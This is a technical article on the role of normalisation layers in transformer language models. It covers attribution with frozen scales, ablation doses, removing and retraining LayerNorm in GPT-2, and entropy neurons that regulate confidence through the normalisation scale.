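Gradient-based methods estimate the importance of many components at once. They multiply each component's output, or the difference between two of its outputs, by the slope of the model's prediction with respect to that output. Normalisation affects the slope. Take a logit $z = w\cdot x/\sigma$, where $x$ is the final stream after mean subtraction and $w$ is the token's row of the unembedding. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the estimated contribution of a component that wrote $c$ is

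$$\frac{w\cdot c}{\sigma} \;-\; z\,\frac{x\cdot c}{\|x\|^2}.$$

The term on the left is direct logit attribution. The subtracted term is the compensation, which is large when the component's output is aligned with the stream and the logit is high. For the fourth entry in the example, the estimate is 0.4 − 1.4 × 0.42 = −0.19.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, remove the compensation by treating $\sigma$ as a constant when they compute gradients, leaving the forward pass unchanged. In the example, this returns the estimate to 0.4. They call this step Layernorm Freeze and credit the idea to an earlier attribution method. Their own method combines it with two other gradient changes, one for softmax and one for places where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. The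 combined method achieved the best results on a public benchmark for finding circuits, but this result doesn't show how much freezing contributed.

Some evidence suggests that normalisation isn't the main weakness of such methods. Attribution patching uses gradients to predict what would happen if a component took the value it has on another input. Baroni and colleagues found that it did not work significantly better in their models without LayerNorm, although researchers had expected it to. However, attribution patching tries to predict the full effect of a replacement, including any rescaling, whereas Edin and colleagues want to credit each component before rescaling happens.

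### Swapping a value instead of deleting it

Only deletion tends to shorten the stream. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10, and a component adds a vector with 0.5 along the stream's direction and 4 at right angles to it. The total length is √(10.5² + 4²) = 11.2. Deleting the component shortens the stream to 10. Replacing its output with a vector twice as long in the opposite direction lengthens the stream to √(9² + 8²) = 12.0, so the next normalisation layer shrinks everything else.

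In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied replacements of this kind. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They then moved the activations of these core neurons from their values on a true statement towards their values on a matching false one, or the reverse, and sometimes well past the target value.

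Every possible replacement for a neuron's activation can be placed on one scale, the dose, which is +1 at the neuron's normal activation, −1 at its activation on the opposite statement and 0 halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, zero ablation on the true statement has a dose of −2, which goes further than swapping in the activation from the false statement (−1). On the false statement, zero ablation has a dose of +2, so it strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

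Many later neurons opposed the right answer in the intact model. This opposition weakened or reversed as the core signal changed, and the change was nearly linear in the range from +1 to −1. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an ablation reveals opposition to the core neurons that was already there, and that these later neurons don't switch on to repair the damage.

Rescaling could have produced a similar pattern, so they measured the final scale in three of their four models, on 50 pairs of statements each. A complete swap changed it only slightly in most cases. When they moved the activation four times as far as a swap would, the stream on true statements became about 12% longer in Qwen2.5-7B and about 14% shorter in Llama-3-8B, so value swapping can change the length in either direction. They take the claim that deletion shortens the stream from Rushing and Nanda without testing it, and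 still recommend a frozen scale for deletions.

They also calculated how much of each neuron's change the final scale could explain. In Qwen, one neuron's contribution on true statements went from −2.86 to +4.08, a change of 6.94. The longer stream multiplied contributions by 0.89, which by itself would have changed −2.86 by 0.31, or 4.5% of the total, and could not have made it positive. This 4.5% was the largest share in twelve comparisons across three neurons. In six of them, rescaling alone would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

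The 4.5% figure is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because the two describe different quantities under different interventions. The 4.5% figure also covers only the final normalisation layer. Earlier ones rescale their inputs too, and the calculation doesn't separate out their effects.

### When freezing gives the wrong answer

A change in the normalisation scale is a real consequence of removing a component. If a researcher wants to know how the model behaves without a head, the scale should be free to change. With the scale frozen, the ablation measures only the head's effects that don't pass through the scale.

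Whether the scale is frozen or recomputed matters most for a component that acts by changing the scale. Suppose the stream has length 10, and a component adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it, in a direction the unembedding ignores. The stream's length becomes 12.5, so the final normalisation layer multiplies every logit by 0.8 and the model becomes less confident. Deleting the component restores the larger logits if the scale is recomputed, but leaves the logits unchanged if the scale is frozen, which makes the component appear useless. GPT-2 has neurons that are thought to regulate confidence in this way, and Baroni and colleagues confirmed that these neurons are inactive in the LN-free models.

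Freezing the divisor can also cause breakage. In the opening example, keeping it at 5 gives the next weights a vector with a root mean square of 0.6, whereas the intact layer's output always has a root mean square of 1. At the final layer this only makes the logits smaller, but at an earlier layer it gives an attention or MLP sublayer a shorter vector than any it received in training.

Freezing the scales is usually worthwhile when ablating a single head. A ratio of 1.05 between the intact and ablated scales can hide nearly all of the head's direct effect, while an input that is 5% too short should barely affect an MLP. But when a researcher ablates much of the network at once, the recorded scales may be far from those the remaining stream would produce, and the frozen run could then contain as much breakage as the ordinary one.

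## Removing the layer and retraining the model

Further training lets the weights around a removed normalisation layer adapt to their new inputs. If a short period of training brings the loss back down, most of the initial damage came either from breakage, which the weights have now corrected, or from removing a function that the rest of the network could take over.

The argument relies on four losses. $L_0$ is the original model's loss, $L_{\mathrm{rem}}$ is the loss immediately after removal, and $L_{\mathrm{ret}}$ is the loss after retraining. $L_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ is the loss of a control copy that gets the same amount of training with its normalisation intact. The immediate damage is $L_{\mathrm{rem}} - L_0$, and the lasting damage is $L_{\mathrm{ret}} - L_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$. The lasting damage includes the effect of losing any function the network couldn't replace, plus any harm from the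 training procedure itself.

### Remove and retrain on images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem in image classifiers. Researchers were testing which pixels mattered by blanking them out and measuring the fall in accuracy. But a picture with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy might fall even if the missing pixels held nothing useful. The paper's solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), blanks the same share of pixels in every training and test image, then trains a network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images.

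Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. Networks trained on the altered photographs averaged 63.53%, so retraining reduced the fall from 76 points to 13.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it held steady until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that the test without retraining gives misleading results.

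However, the linear model may have been using the uninformative features. All 16 features share a noise term, and a model can cancel it by subtracting an uninformative feature from an informative one. Suppose three features are $A = s + n$, $B = n$ and $C = s + 2n$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ the shared noise. If each feature also has a little noise of its own, the best linear estimate of $s$ is nearly $A - B$. Blanking out $B$ leaves $s + n$, so the estimate gets worse. After retraining, the model can use $2A - C$, which also cancels the shared noise and leaves $s$. The retrained model therefore does well without $B$ even though the first model depended on it.

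Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every member of a redundant set is removed, and that the retrained network is not the one under study. The second problem is milder for normalisation because researchers continue training from the pretrained weights instead of starting again, but those weights can still change a great deal.

### Replacing the layers one at a time

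Heimersheim tried to make each change to GPT-2 Small small enough for the weights to absorb before the next. His best run lasted 1,200 steps of 491,520 tokens each:

| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| 0–200 | Ordinary fine-tuning, all layers normalising |
| 200–420 | Fix the scale before one MLP every 20 steps |
| 440–660 | Fix the scale on one query and key path every 20 steps |
| 680–1,010 | Fix the scale on one value path every 30 steps |
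| 1,040 | Fix the final layer's scale |
| 1,060 | Drop the special constant for end-of-text tokens |
| 1,160 | Drop the special constant for first tokens |

A run of about 1,000 steps took around two hours on one GPU.

The exact timetable mattered little as long as the changes were gradual. Four of Heimersheim's five runs ended with losses on web text between 3.000 and 3.014, although they took anywhere from 1,000 to 2,450 steps. The run that made every removal at a different step avoided large spikes but finished at 3.006, slightly worse than the best. Only the run that fixed all the layers inside the blocks at once did clearly worse, with a loss of 3.130.

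Baroni and colleagues found that this method also worked on GPT-2 Medium, but exploding gradients ruined the runs on GPT-2 Large and XL. They believe the cause was a mismatch between the constant and the standard deviation the layer would have computed, which would be breakage in the sense used here. They also found that the original code had a bug and did not apply the first-token constant correctly. Fixing the bug made the removals smoother, but dropping that constant at the end then almost always caused a spike that the model couldn't recover from.

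Their own method therefore uses one constant per layer, updated until the moment of replacement, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b,s}\big[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\big].$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation of token $s$ in sequence $b$, measured just before the final normalisation layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The penalty still applies to those tokens, so training pulls their unusually long vectors towards the common length.

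Baroni and colleagues kept the order of MLPs, queries and keys, values, and final layer, but moved much faster. GPT-2 Small needs 37 replacements, because each attention layer's normalisation is replaced once for queries and keys and once for values. They began at step 20, left only two or three steps between replacements, made the last one at step 104 and trained until step 300. For GPT-2 XL, they made 145 replacements between steps 50 and 722 and took the final model at step 800. At roughly half a million tokens per step, that is about 157 million tokens for Small and 413 million for XL, so a model with 12 times as many parameters needed only 2.6 times as much data. They caution that they have too few data points to establish a scaling law.

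Each control kept every LayerNorm and was fine-tuned without the penalty, for the same number of steps and on the same learning-rate schedule as its LN-free counterpart.

### Losses from GPT-2 Small to XL

Baroni and colleagues report the losses below for held-out text from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They also used OpenWebText for fine-tuning.

| Model | Steps | Original | Control | LN-free | LN-free minus control |
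|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | +0.0671 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | +0.0252 |
| Large | 600 | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | +0.0144 |
| XL | 800 | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | +0.0253 |

Every LN-free model has a lower loss than the original GPT-2, but the controls have a lower loss still. This shows that the improvement comes from extra training on this dataset, and that removing normalisation raises the loss slightly. Without the controls, a reader might conclude that removing normalisation improves GPT-2.

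Fine-tuning on OpenWebText tends to make the models worse on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, so the controls matter there too. The Pile losses are for a filtered version that leaves out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Control | LN-free | LN-free minus original | LN-free minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.7899 | 2.8112 | 2.8757 | +0.0858 | +0.0645 |
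| Medium | 2.5390 | 2.5724 | 2.6352 | +0.0962 | +0.0628 |
| Large | 2.4347 | 2.5074 | 2.5159 | +0.0812 | +0.0085 |
| XL | 2.3739 | 2.3821 | 2.3992 | +0.0253 | +0.0171 |

The LN-free GPT-2 Large is 0.081 worse than the original and its fine-tuned control is 0.073 worse, so about nine tenths of the deterioration comes from the fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues report a deterioration of 0.03 to 0.1 on this dataset, measured against the best-performing baseline, which here is always the original model. Relative to the controls, the deterioration is between 0.01 and 0.06.

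The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version still reports the loss increase of 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, which matches the preprint's 0.0253 to two decimal places. It gives no losses for the smaller models.

A gap of a few hundredths is small next to the damage from removing every layer at once, but it isn't negligible for a language model. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking a 117-million-parameter model to 93 million would make a difference of roughly 0.05. His LN-free model scored 29.51% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, against 30.01% for its control. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so GPT-2 Small scores too close to chance for this test to reveal much.

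The controls don't fully isolate the effect of removing LayerNorm. Only the LN-free models were trained with the penalty on uneven standard deviations, so the gap in loss between them and the controls includes any effect of the penalty. Training a copy with the penalty but with its LayerNorms intact would separate the two effects. Each table entry also comes from a single model, so the tables don't show how much the loss would vary between training runs.

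### The gap that longer training left

Baroni and colleagues found that the gap between their LN-free models and the controls stayed roughly constant with longer training, though they had expected it to close. They concluded that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit that further fine-tuning can't replace.

Heimersheim's earlier runs are consistent with this. An LN-free model trained for 1,000 steps was 0.025 behind a control trained for 1,000 steps, and one trained for 2,450 steps was 0.032 behind a control trained for 2,000. More than doubling the training didn't close the gap, although the longer run was still removing special constants at step 2,040.

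One would expect a constant gap if part of the functional effect has no substitute. But the gap could also mean that the removal procedure pushed the weights into a slightly worse region, and that the learning rate late in fine-tuning is too low to move them out. Baroni and colleagues list the removal procedure among the possible causes, along with the absence of LayerNorm and the loss of neurons that regulate confidence.

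### A failure on rare text

Filtering The Pile hides a serious failure in the LN-free GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered version, its average loss was 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original model. Filtering reduced the LN-free model's average loss to 2.40. The typical token was barely affected, with a median loss of 1.09 for the LN-free model and 1.01 for the original. The top of the range covering 99.9% of tokens was also similar, at 48.6 and 43.0.

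Baroni and colleagues traced the high average loss to three samples out of 10,000. All three contain characters or character combinations that never occur in OpenWebText, such as a form feed (an old printer code for a new page) right after a line break. The loss at some of these tokens was as high as 5 million. The evaluation covered 10.2 million tokens, so an average excess of about 128 means a total excess of about 1.3 billion. Spread across three samples of about 1,000 tokens each, that is more than 400,000 per token.

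The failure also spread to ordinary words. After the loss exploded, words such as "as", "may" and "be" in one sample, a court ruling about health insurance, had losses of roughly 900 to 1,900. A plausible explanation is that the strange token produced a very long vector, and attention copied information from it to later tokens. An intact normalisation layer would have scaled that vector down to the usual length before any sublayer received it. The final normalisation layer would also have limited the size of the logits, and therefore the loss at any one position.

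Fine-tuning can adjust the weights so that vectors keep a steady length on text like the fine-tuning data, but their length may still vary on other text. A low average loss on web text therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 XL can do without normalisation on unusual input. Filtering is reasonable for measuring typical performance, but it removes the sequences on which per-token division might matter most.

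### Removing every layer through one gate

Both sequential procedures assume that the layers must go one at a time, because fixing all the scales at once breaks the model. Kanavalau and colleagues show that this isn't necessary if each layer changes gradually. The RMSNorm version of their TaperNorm layer computes

$$\mathrm{TaperNorm}(x;g) = g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x}{r} + (1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot x,$$

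where $r$ is the token's root mean square and $c$ is the least-squares constant described earlier. The second gain, $\tilde\gamma$, starts as a copy of $\gamma$ and then trains separately. A single gate $g$ controls all the selected layers. It stays at 1 during a warm-up period, then falls smoothly to 0, when the layer becomes a fixed linear map.

Suppose $c$ is 0.2 and a token's root mean square is 10, so normalisation multiplies its vector by 0.1. With the gate at 0.5 and the two gains still equal, the multiplier is 0.15, which makes the vector 1.5 times its normal length. With the gate at 0, the multiplier is 0.2 and the vector is twice its normal length. The final mismatch with the next weights is the same as after a sudden replacement, but training can adjust those weights gradually.

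Kanavalau and colleagues first trained small models, with between 1 and 30 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They ran each configuration six times. When the gate removed every normalisation layer except the final one, the loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than with RMSNorm throughout. For the largest model, it was 1.2859 instead of 1.2768. Removing the final normalisation layer as well raised the loss by 0.8% to 1.8%, excluding one outlier run. These models lost their normalisation while they were still learning the task, so the results show how well a small transformer can learn without it but don't measure how much a fully trained model relies on it.

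Removing the final layer was less stable. With that layer in place, the length of the last vector doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient doesn't favour a longer vector. Without it, the logits grow with the vector, and scaling them up reduces the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. If the correct token has probability $p$ and leads its nearest rival by $m$ logits, the loss falls at a rate of at least $(1-p)m$ per unit increase in the log of the vector's length. For logits of 3, 2 and 0 with the first token correct, a 1% increase in length lowers the loss by about 0.0036. Over many steps, this effect steadily pushes the logits up.

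Kanavalau and colleagues saw this growth in their runs and suppressed it with a penalty that keeps the scale statistic of the last vector near a fixed target. The penalty applies only during training, but it replaces part of what the final normalisation layer did.

They then fine-tuned the four GPT-2 models with Baroni and colleagues' hyperparameters and compared them with the same controls. The table shows the increase in loss over the control on OpenWebText.

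| Model | Sequential removal | Gated, final layer kept | Gated, all layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.0671 | +0.0458 | +0.0559 |
| Medium | +0.0252 | +0.0160 | +0.0325 |
| Large | +0.0144 | +0.0037 | −0.0010 |
| XL | +0.0253 | +0.0345 | +0.0506 |

Neither method is consistently better. Sequential removal and full gated removal both produce a GPT-2 without per-token division, yet for XL their losses differ by 0.025, as much as the entire increase in loss from sequential removal. The gap that remains after retraining therefore depends partly on the method, so 0.0253 is not a measure of normalisation's value to GPT-2 XL. The tiny improvement for Large probably means little, since the control came from a different study's training run.

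The gated models also avoided the extreme failure on The Pile. The original GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.44, compared with 2.53 for the gated version that kept its final normalisation layer and 2.65 for the version with all its normalisation layers removed. Some damage remained, but removing normalisation evidently does not have to raise the loss to 130.

In the earlier experiments, removing all the normalisation layers at once destroyed GPT-2 because the change was abrupt. With the gate, the same weights can adapt even though all the layers change together, because they change slowly.

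### Other architectures and other replacements

Somani's modified GPT-2 used sparsemax, which can give tokens an attention weight of exactly zero, instead of softmax, and a simpler activation function made of two straight lines instead of GELU. He replaced its LayerNorms in sequence while fine-tuning for 5,000 steps, or 1.3 billion tokens. The last 1,600 steps came after the final replacement. The loss on OpenWebText rose by only 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056, so recovery doesn't depend on softmax or GELU.

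The 0.0087 difference is measured against the model before removal, not against a copy that trained for another 5,000 steps with its LayerNorms intact. Such a copy would probably have improved, in which case removal harmed the model by more than 0.0087. The extra training clearly changed the model in other ways, because perplexity on a second dataset, WikiText-103, fell from 57.2 to 52.5. Somani notes that the additional steps may explain part of that improvement. But his model had already trained on OpenWebText, so further training on it should help less than it helped the original GPT-2.

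Retraining doesn't always restore a model's performance. *LENS* (2026) replaced both LayerNorm and softmax throughout Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, with new learnable operations. After two epochs of retraining on 624,000 samples from The Pile, the model's language ability remained badly damaged. Since both operations changed together, the failure can't be attributed specifically to the loss of LayerNorm. One successful run shows that a model of that kind can work without the layer, but a failed run doesn't show that it can't, because a different training schedule might have succeeded.

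Some researchers replace normalisation with another non-linear function. Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each entry of the vector, with a learned $\alpha$. It doesn't compute any statistic across the token's vector, but it does limit the size of each entry, because tanh stays between -1 and 1. Kanavalau and colleagues describe it as competitive with ordinary normalisation in several settings, and mention a similar, later function called Derf. Since these models are trained with the replacement functions in place, their success is evidence about which architectures can learn to model language. It doesn't show how a pretrained model would behave if its normalisation layers were removed, and tanh could be serving some of the same purposes as normalisation.

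### Dispensable but possibly in use

Heimersheim took the good performance of his LN-free models as a sign that LayerNorm isn't important in language modelling. Baroni and colleagues went further in their 2025 preprint, writing that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the September 2025 workshop version, they claimed instead that LayerNorm is "not essential at inference" for comparable performance. The ICLR abstract limits this claim to "these models", and the paper's title now begins with "Small Transformers".

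The later wording fits the evidence better. A low loss after retraining doesn't show that the original weights made no use of the division, just as the success of $2A - C$ doesn't show that the first linear model didn't use $B$.

Direct evidence shows that retraining changed how GPT-2 handles scale. The first token's vector, which becomes far longer than the others in the original GPT-2 Medium, keeps a length of roughly 300 to 500 throughout the LN-free version. The new weights no longer produce the large differences in length that the old layers had to correct. The penalty encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it. The sublayers therefore now do in advance some of what the normalisation layers did afterwards, so the LN-free model differs from the original by more than a few corrected scales.

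GPT-2 Small was retrained on 157 million tokens in total, which seems too few for it to learn an elaborate new mechanism. The short retraining probably doesn't rule out a substitute like this, though, because keeping a few unusual vectors shorter may require only modest changes to a few attention heads and MLPs.

Interpretability researchers often treat the scale statistic as a constant when they analyse an ordinary model. Heimersheim argued that his result makes this approximation less likely to hide important behaviour. But his model works with constant scales only after fine-tuning, as he acknowledges, which weakens the argument because researchers apply the approximation to models without that fine-tuning.

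Somani ran into the same ambiguity when he replaced attention heads instead of normalisation layers, and he found a way to resolve it. He wanted two heads of his norm-free model to choose the right closing quotation mark by following simple programs. After he retrained the whole model, it gave the right answers, but it still did when he removed both programs, so other parts of the network were producing them. Retraining might have created this alternative route, or the route might have existed all along.

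To find out, he zeroed the two heads in the model from before this retraining. It still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts, so the alternative route already covered 98% of cases, and retraining had only extended it to the remaining 24. He then started again and trained only the weights inside the replaced heads. Zeroing those heads after this training gave exactly the same behaviour as zeroing them before it, so the training couldn't have created a new way around them.

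Baroni and colleagues allowed every weight to change while removing the normalisation layers, so their procedure did not prevent the model from learning a substitute for the layers' division.

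## What normalisation contributes in a trained model

A low loss after retraining shows that GPT-2 can do without per-token division, but not what the division did in the original model. If a normalisation layer has a function, removing it should have specific effects that a researcher can predict from the layer's formula. Breakage has less specific effects, because weights that receive the wrong inputs compute everything badly.

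### A network with no other non-linearity

The simplest cases are toy models in which LayerNorm is the only non-linear step. Baroni and colleagues cite Eric Winsor's 2022 post *Re-examining LayerNorm* as evidence that LayerNorm can implement complex non-linear functions in such models.

An affine map followed by LayerNorm and a threshold can compute XOR, which no affine function of the inputs can compute. Suppose two inputs, $a$ and $b$, are each +1 or −1, and an affine map turns them into the vector $(s, -s, 1, -1)$, where $s = a + b$. The entries have mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{(s^2+1)/2}$. If $a$ and $b$ differ, $s$ is 0, the standard deviation is 0.71, and LayerNorm turns the third entry into 1.41. If they agree, $s$ is 2 or −2, the standard deviation is 1.58, and the third entry becomes 0.63. A threshold at 1 therefore separates the pairs that differ from the pairs that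 agree.

Replacing the standard deviation with a constant makes the third entry the same for all four inputs. Retraining can't restore the function, because a chain of affine maps is affine, so the lasting damage comes entirely from losing that function.

GPT-2 has other non-linear steps, including GELU and softmax, so a retrained GPT-2 could compute a function like this using those instead. The example shows what a normalisation layer can do, but it takes experiments to find out whether the normalisation layers in a trained language model do anything similar.

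### Neurons that lower confidence

In the toy example, changing one part of the vector changes the divisor, which changes the size of another part. Some neurons in trained language models make predictions less confident through the same effect.

A neuron here is one entry of the MLP's hidden vector. When it is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Researchers had previously found neurons in GPT-2's last MLP that had unusually long output vectors but little direct effect on the logits. This was puzzling because weight decay shrinks weights throughout training, so a long vector with no use should have become shorter.

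Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained how these neurons affect predictions in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding turns a vector of 768 entries into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank directions in the stream by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. For roughly the last dozen, the amplification was close to zero, so these directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. The neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Stolfo and colleagues call the directions an effective null space and the neurons entropy neurons, while Baroni and colleagues also use the name confidence neurons.

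A vector in the null space of the unembedding matrix still adds to the length of the residual stream. The final normalisation layer therefore divides by a larger number, which shrinks every logit.

Suppose tokens A and B have scores of 20 and 10 before the final division, and the scale statistic is 5. A confidence neuron then raises the scale statistic to 10 by adding a vector that lies in the null space and is at right angles to the rest of the stream. The entropy in the table, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how spread out the probabilities are.

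| | Neuron inactive | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| Scale statistic | 5 | 10 |
| Logits of A and B | 4 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Probabilities of A and B | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Entropy | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Loss if A is correct | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Loss if B is correct | 2.13 | 1.31 |

A still has a higher probability than B, but the model is less confident. This raises the loss a little when A is correct and lowers it by more when B is correct. The neuron lowers the average loss whenever A is correct less than about 81% of the time. At 75%, for example, the average loss falls from 0.63 to 0.56.

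The arithmetic also explains why the output vectors are so long. When two vectors are at right angles, the length of their sum is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Doubling the scale statistic therefore requires adding a vector 1.7 times as long as the rest of the stream, and even a 10% increase requires one 46% as long.

### The test with a live and a frozen scale

If these neurons work by changing the scale, ablating them should have little effect when the scale is frozen. Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated one neuron at a time. Writing $n_i$ for the neuron's activation, $\bar n_i$ for its average and $w_i$ for its output vector, this changes the final stream from $x$ to

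$$x_{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_i.$$

They then calculated the loss after ablation in two ways. The total effect lets the final LayerNorm compute a new scale from $x_{-i}$, while the direct effect keeps the divisor from $x$:

$$\mathrm{TE}_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(x) - \ell(x_{-i})\big|, \qquad \mathrm{DE}_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(x) - \ell_{\text{frozen}}(x_{-i})\big|.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the actual next token, and the subscript "frozen" means the divisor is still $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\varepsilon}$. The layer subtracts the new mean in both cases. $1 - \mathrm{DE}_i/\mathrm{TE}_i$ measures how much of the effect depends on the scale. In the example with A and B, freezing the scale statistic at 10 leaves the logits at 2 and 1 when the neuron is removed, so the direct effect is zero and $1 - \mathrm{DE}_i/\mathrm{TE}_i$ is 1.

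Stolfo and colleagues applied the test to six confidence neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed substantially for the confidence neurons, where the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. Neurons that wrote more of their output into the null space also depended more on the scale.

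This is good evidence of a functional effect. Only the final normalisation layer and the unembedding follow the last MLP, so the ablation can't disturb another attention or MLP sublayer. The comparison with random neurons also shows that mean ablation alone doesn't produce the gap.

But the size of the total effect doesn't show how useful a neuron is, because Stolfo and colleagues averaged absolute changes in loss. Removing the neuron in the example lowers the loss by 0.19 when A is correct and raises it by 0.81 when B is correct. If A is correct 75% of the time, the average absolute change is 0.34, but the average loss rises by only 0.06.

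They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. LLaMA 2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism doesn't depend on LayerNorm's mean subtraction.

Individual tokens show the same trade-off as the example. Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small at its average and compared the losses. The uncapped neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right, but prevented very large losses where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

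Neuron 2378 matters most in repetitive text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text, which made the second half of each sequence highly predictable. When they capped the neuron's activation in the second half at its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. When they forced three attention heads that detect repetition to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell close to its first-half level. Its activity therefore depends on earlier parts of the network detecting the repetition.

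### The same neurons without per-token division

In an LN-free model, a confidence neuron can still increase the norm of the residual stream, but the divisor is fixed. Ablating the neuron should therefore have almost no effect on the predictions, even if the neuron itself hasn't changed.

Baroni and colleagues tested this prediction in 2025. They ranked the neurons in GPT-2 Medium's last MLP by the length of each neuron's output vector divided by a measure of how unevenly that vector changes the logits. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the LN-free model.

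They then mean-ablated each neuron on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered version of The Pile. Each ablation raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium, with neuron 3144 having the largest effect, but this effect disappeared in the LN-free model. Ablating all three neurons together lowered the original model's entropy by just over 3% but changed its loss by only 0.1%. Neither measure changed measurably in the LN-free model.

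Much of this result follows from algebra, since a vector in the null space can't affect the logits when the divisor is constant. The experiment also shows that the neurons and the null space both survived fine-tuning. In the LN-free model, the neurons still have long output vectors that barely affect the logits directly, but they can no longer act by changing the divisor. Such a specific, predictable change distinguishes a functional effect from general breakage.

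However, the ablations also had a smaller effect in the fine-tuned control, which kept all its LayerNorms. Baroni and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning settings caused this, and found that the null space had become slightly smaller. Some of the difference between the original and LN-free models therefore comes from fine-tuning. Removing normalisation explains the rest, which is the drop from the control's reduced effect to none.

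### How much overconfidence the neurons explain

A model should become more confident when it loses neurons that lower its confidence, and the LN-free GPT-2 Medium is more confident than the original. Its average entropy is 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, roughly the difference between choosing evenly among 13 tokens and among 17.

The LN-free model is also less well calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence in its predictions and how often they are correct, is 0.034. The 2025 preprint gives the original model's error as 0.0019, which falls outside its own 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The intended value is probably 0.019, close to the 0.022 reported for the original GPT-2 XL. If so, the error rose by about 80%.

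The three neurons would explain little more than a quarter of the fall in entropy. Entropy fell by 0.33, or 11.5%, whereas ablating all three in the original model lowered it by just over 3%. Other confidence neurons may account for some of the rest, but the preprint gives no entropy for GPT-2 Medium's fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning could also be responsible for part of it.

Baroni and colleagues doubt that losing these neurons explains all the overconfidence. They suggest that the attention and MLP sublayers may represent uncertainty less well because their input vectors now vary more in length. If so, some of the overconfidence would be breakage that retraining did not repair. Their 2026 conference slides still list the cause as a question for further work.

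They support their doubt with an experiment on GPT-2 Small. Ablating the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned control brought its entropy to about 2.785, the same as the LN-free model's. The LN-free model's loss on this dataset was 0.0645 higher than the control's before the ablation, and a difference of about 0.06 remained afterwards. They concluded that the overconfidence must have more complex causes. The result fits better, however, with the idea that losing the neurons could explain the whole difference in average entropy between these two models, while something else explains the difference in loss.

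Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence without using the normalisation scale. These neurons change the logits directly, moving the model's predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. Removing normalisation therefore leaves the model with some ways to adjust its confidence, and retraining could strengthen them.

The figures for GPT-2 XL include a control, and they change the interpretation. They all come from 1,000 sequences of the filtered version of The Pile. The third row is loss minus entropy. For a perfectly calibrated model, the two are equal on average, so a larger difference suggests more overconfidence.

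| GPT-2 XL | Original | Control | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The LN-free model has lower entropy than the original but higher entropy than the control, so removing normalisation didn't make GPT-2 XL more confident than fine-tuning alone did. Most of the increase in the third row also appears in the control. The LN-free model and the control were both fine-tuned on OpenWebText, which may have made them overconfident on the more varied text of The Pile. Only the calibration error sets the LN-free model apart, and the difference is small.

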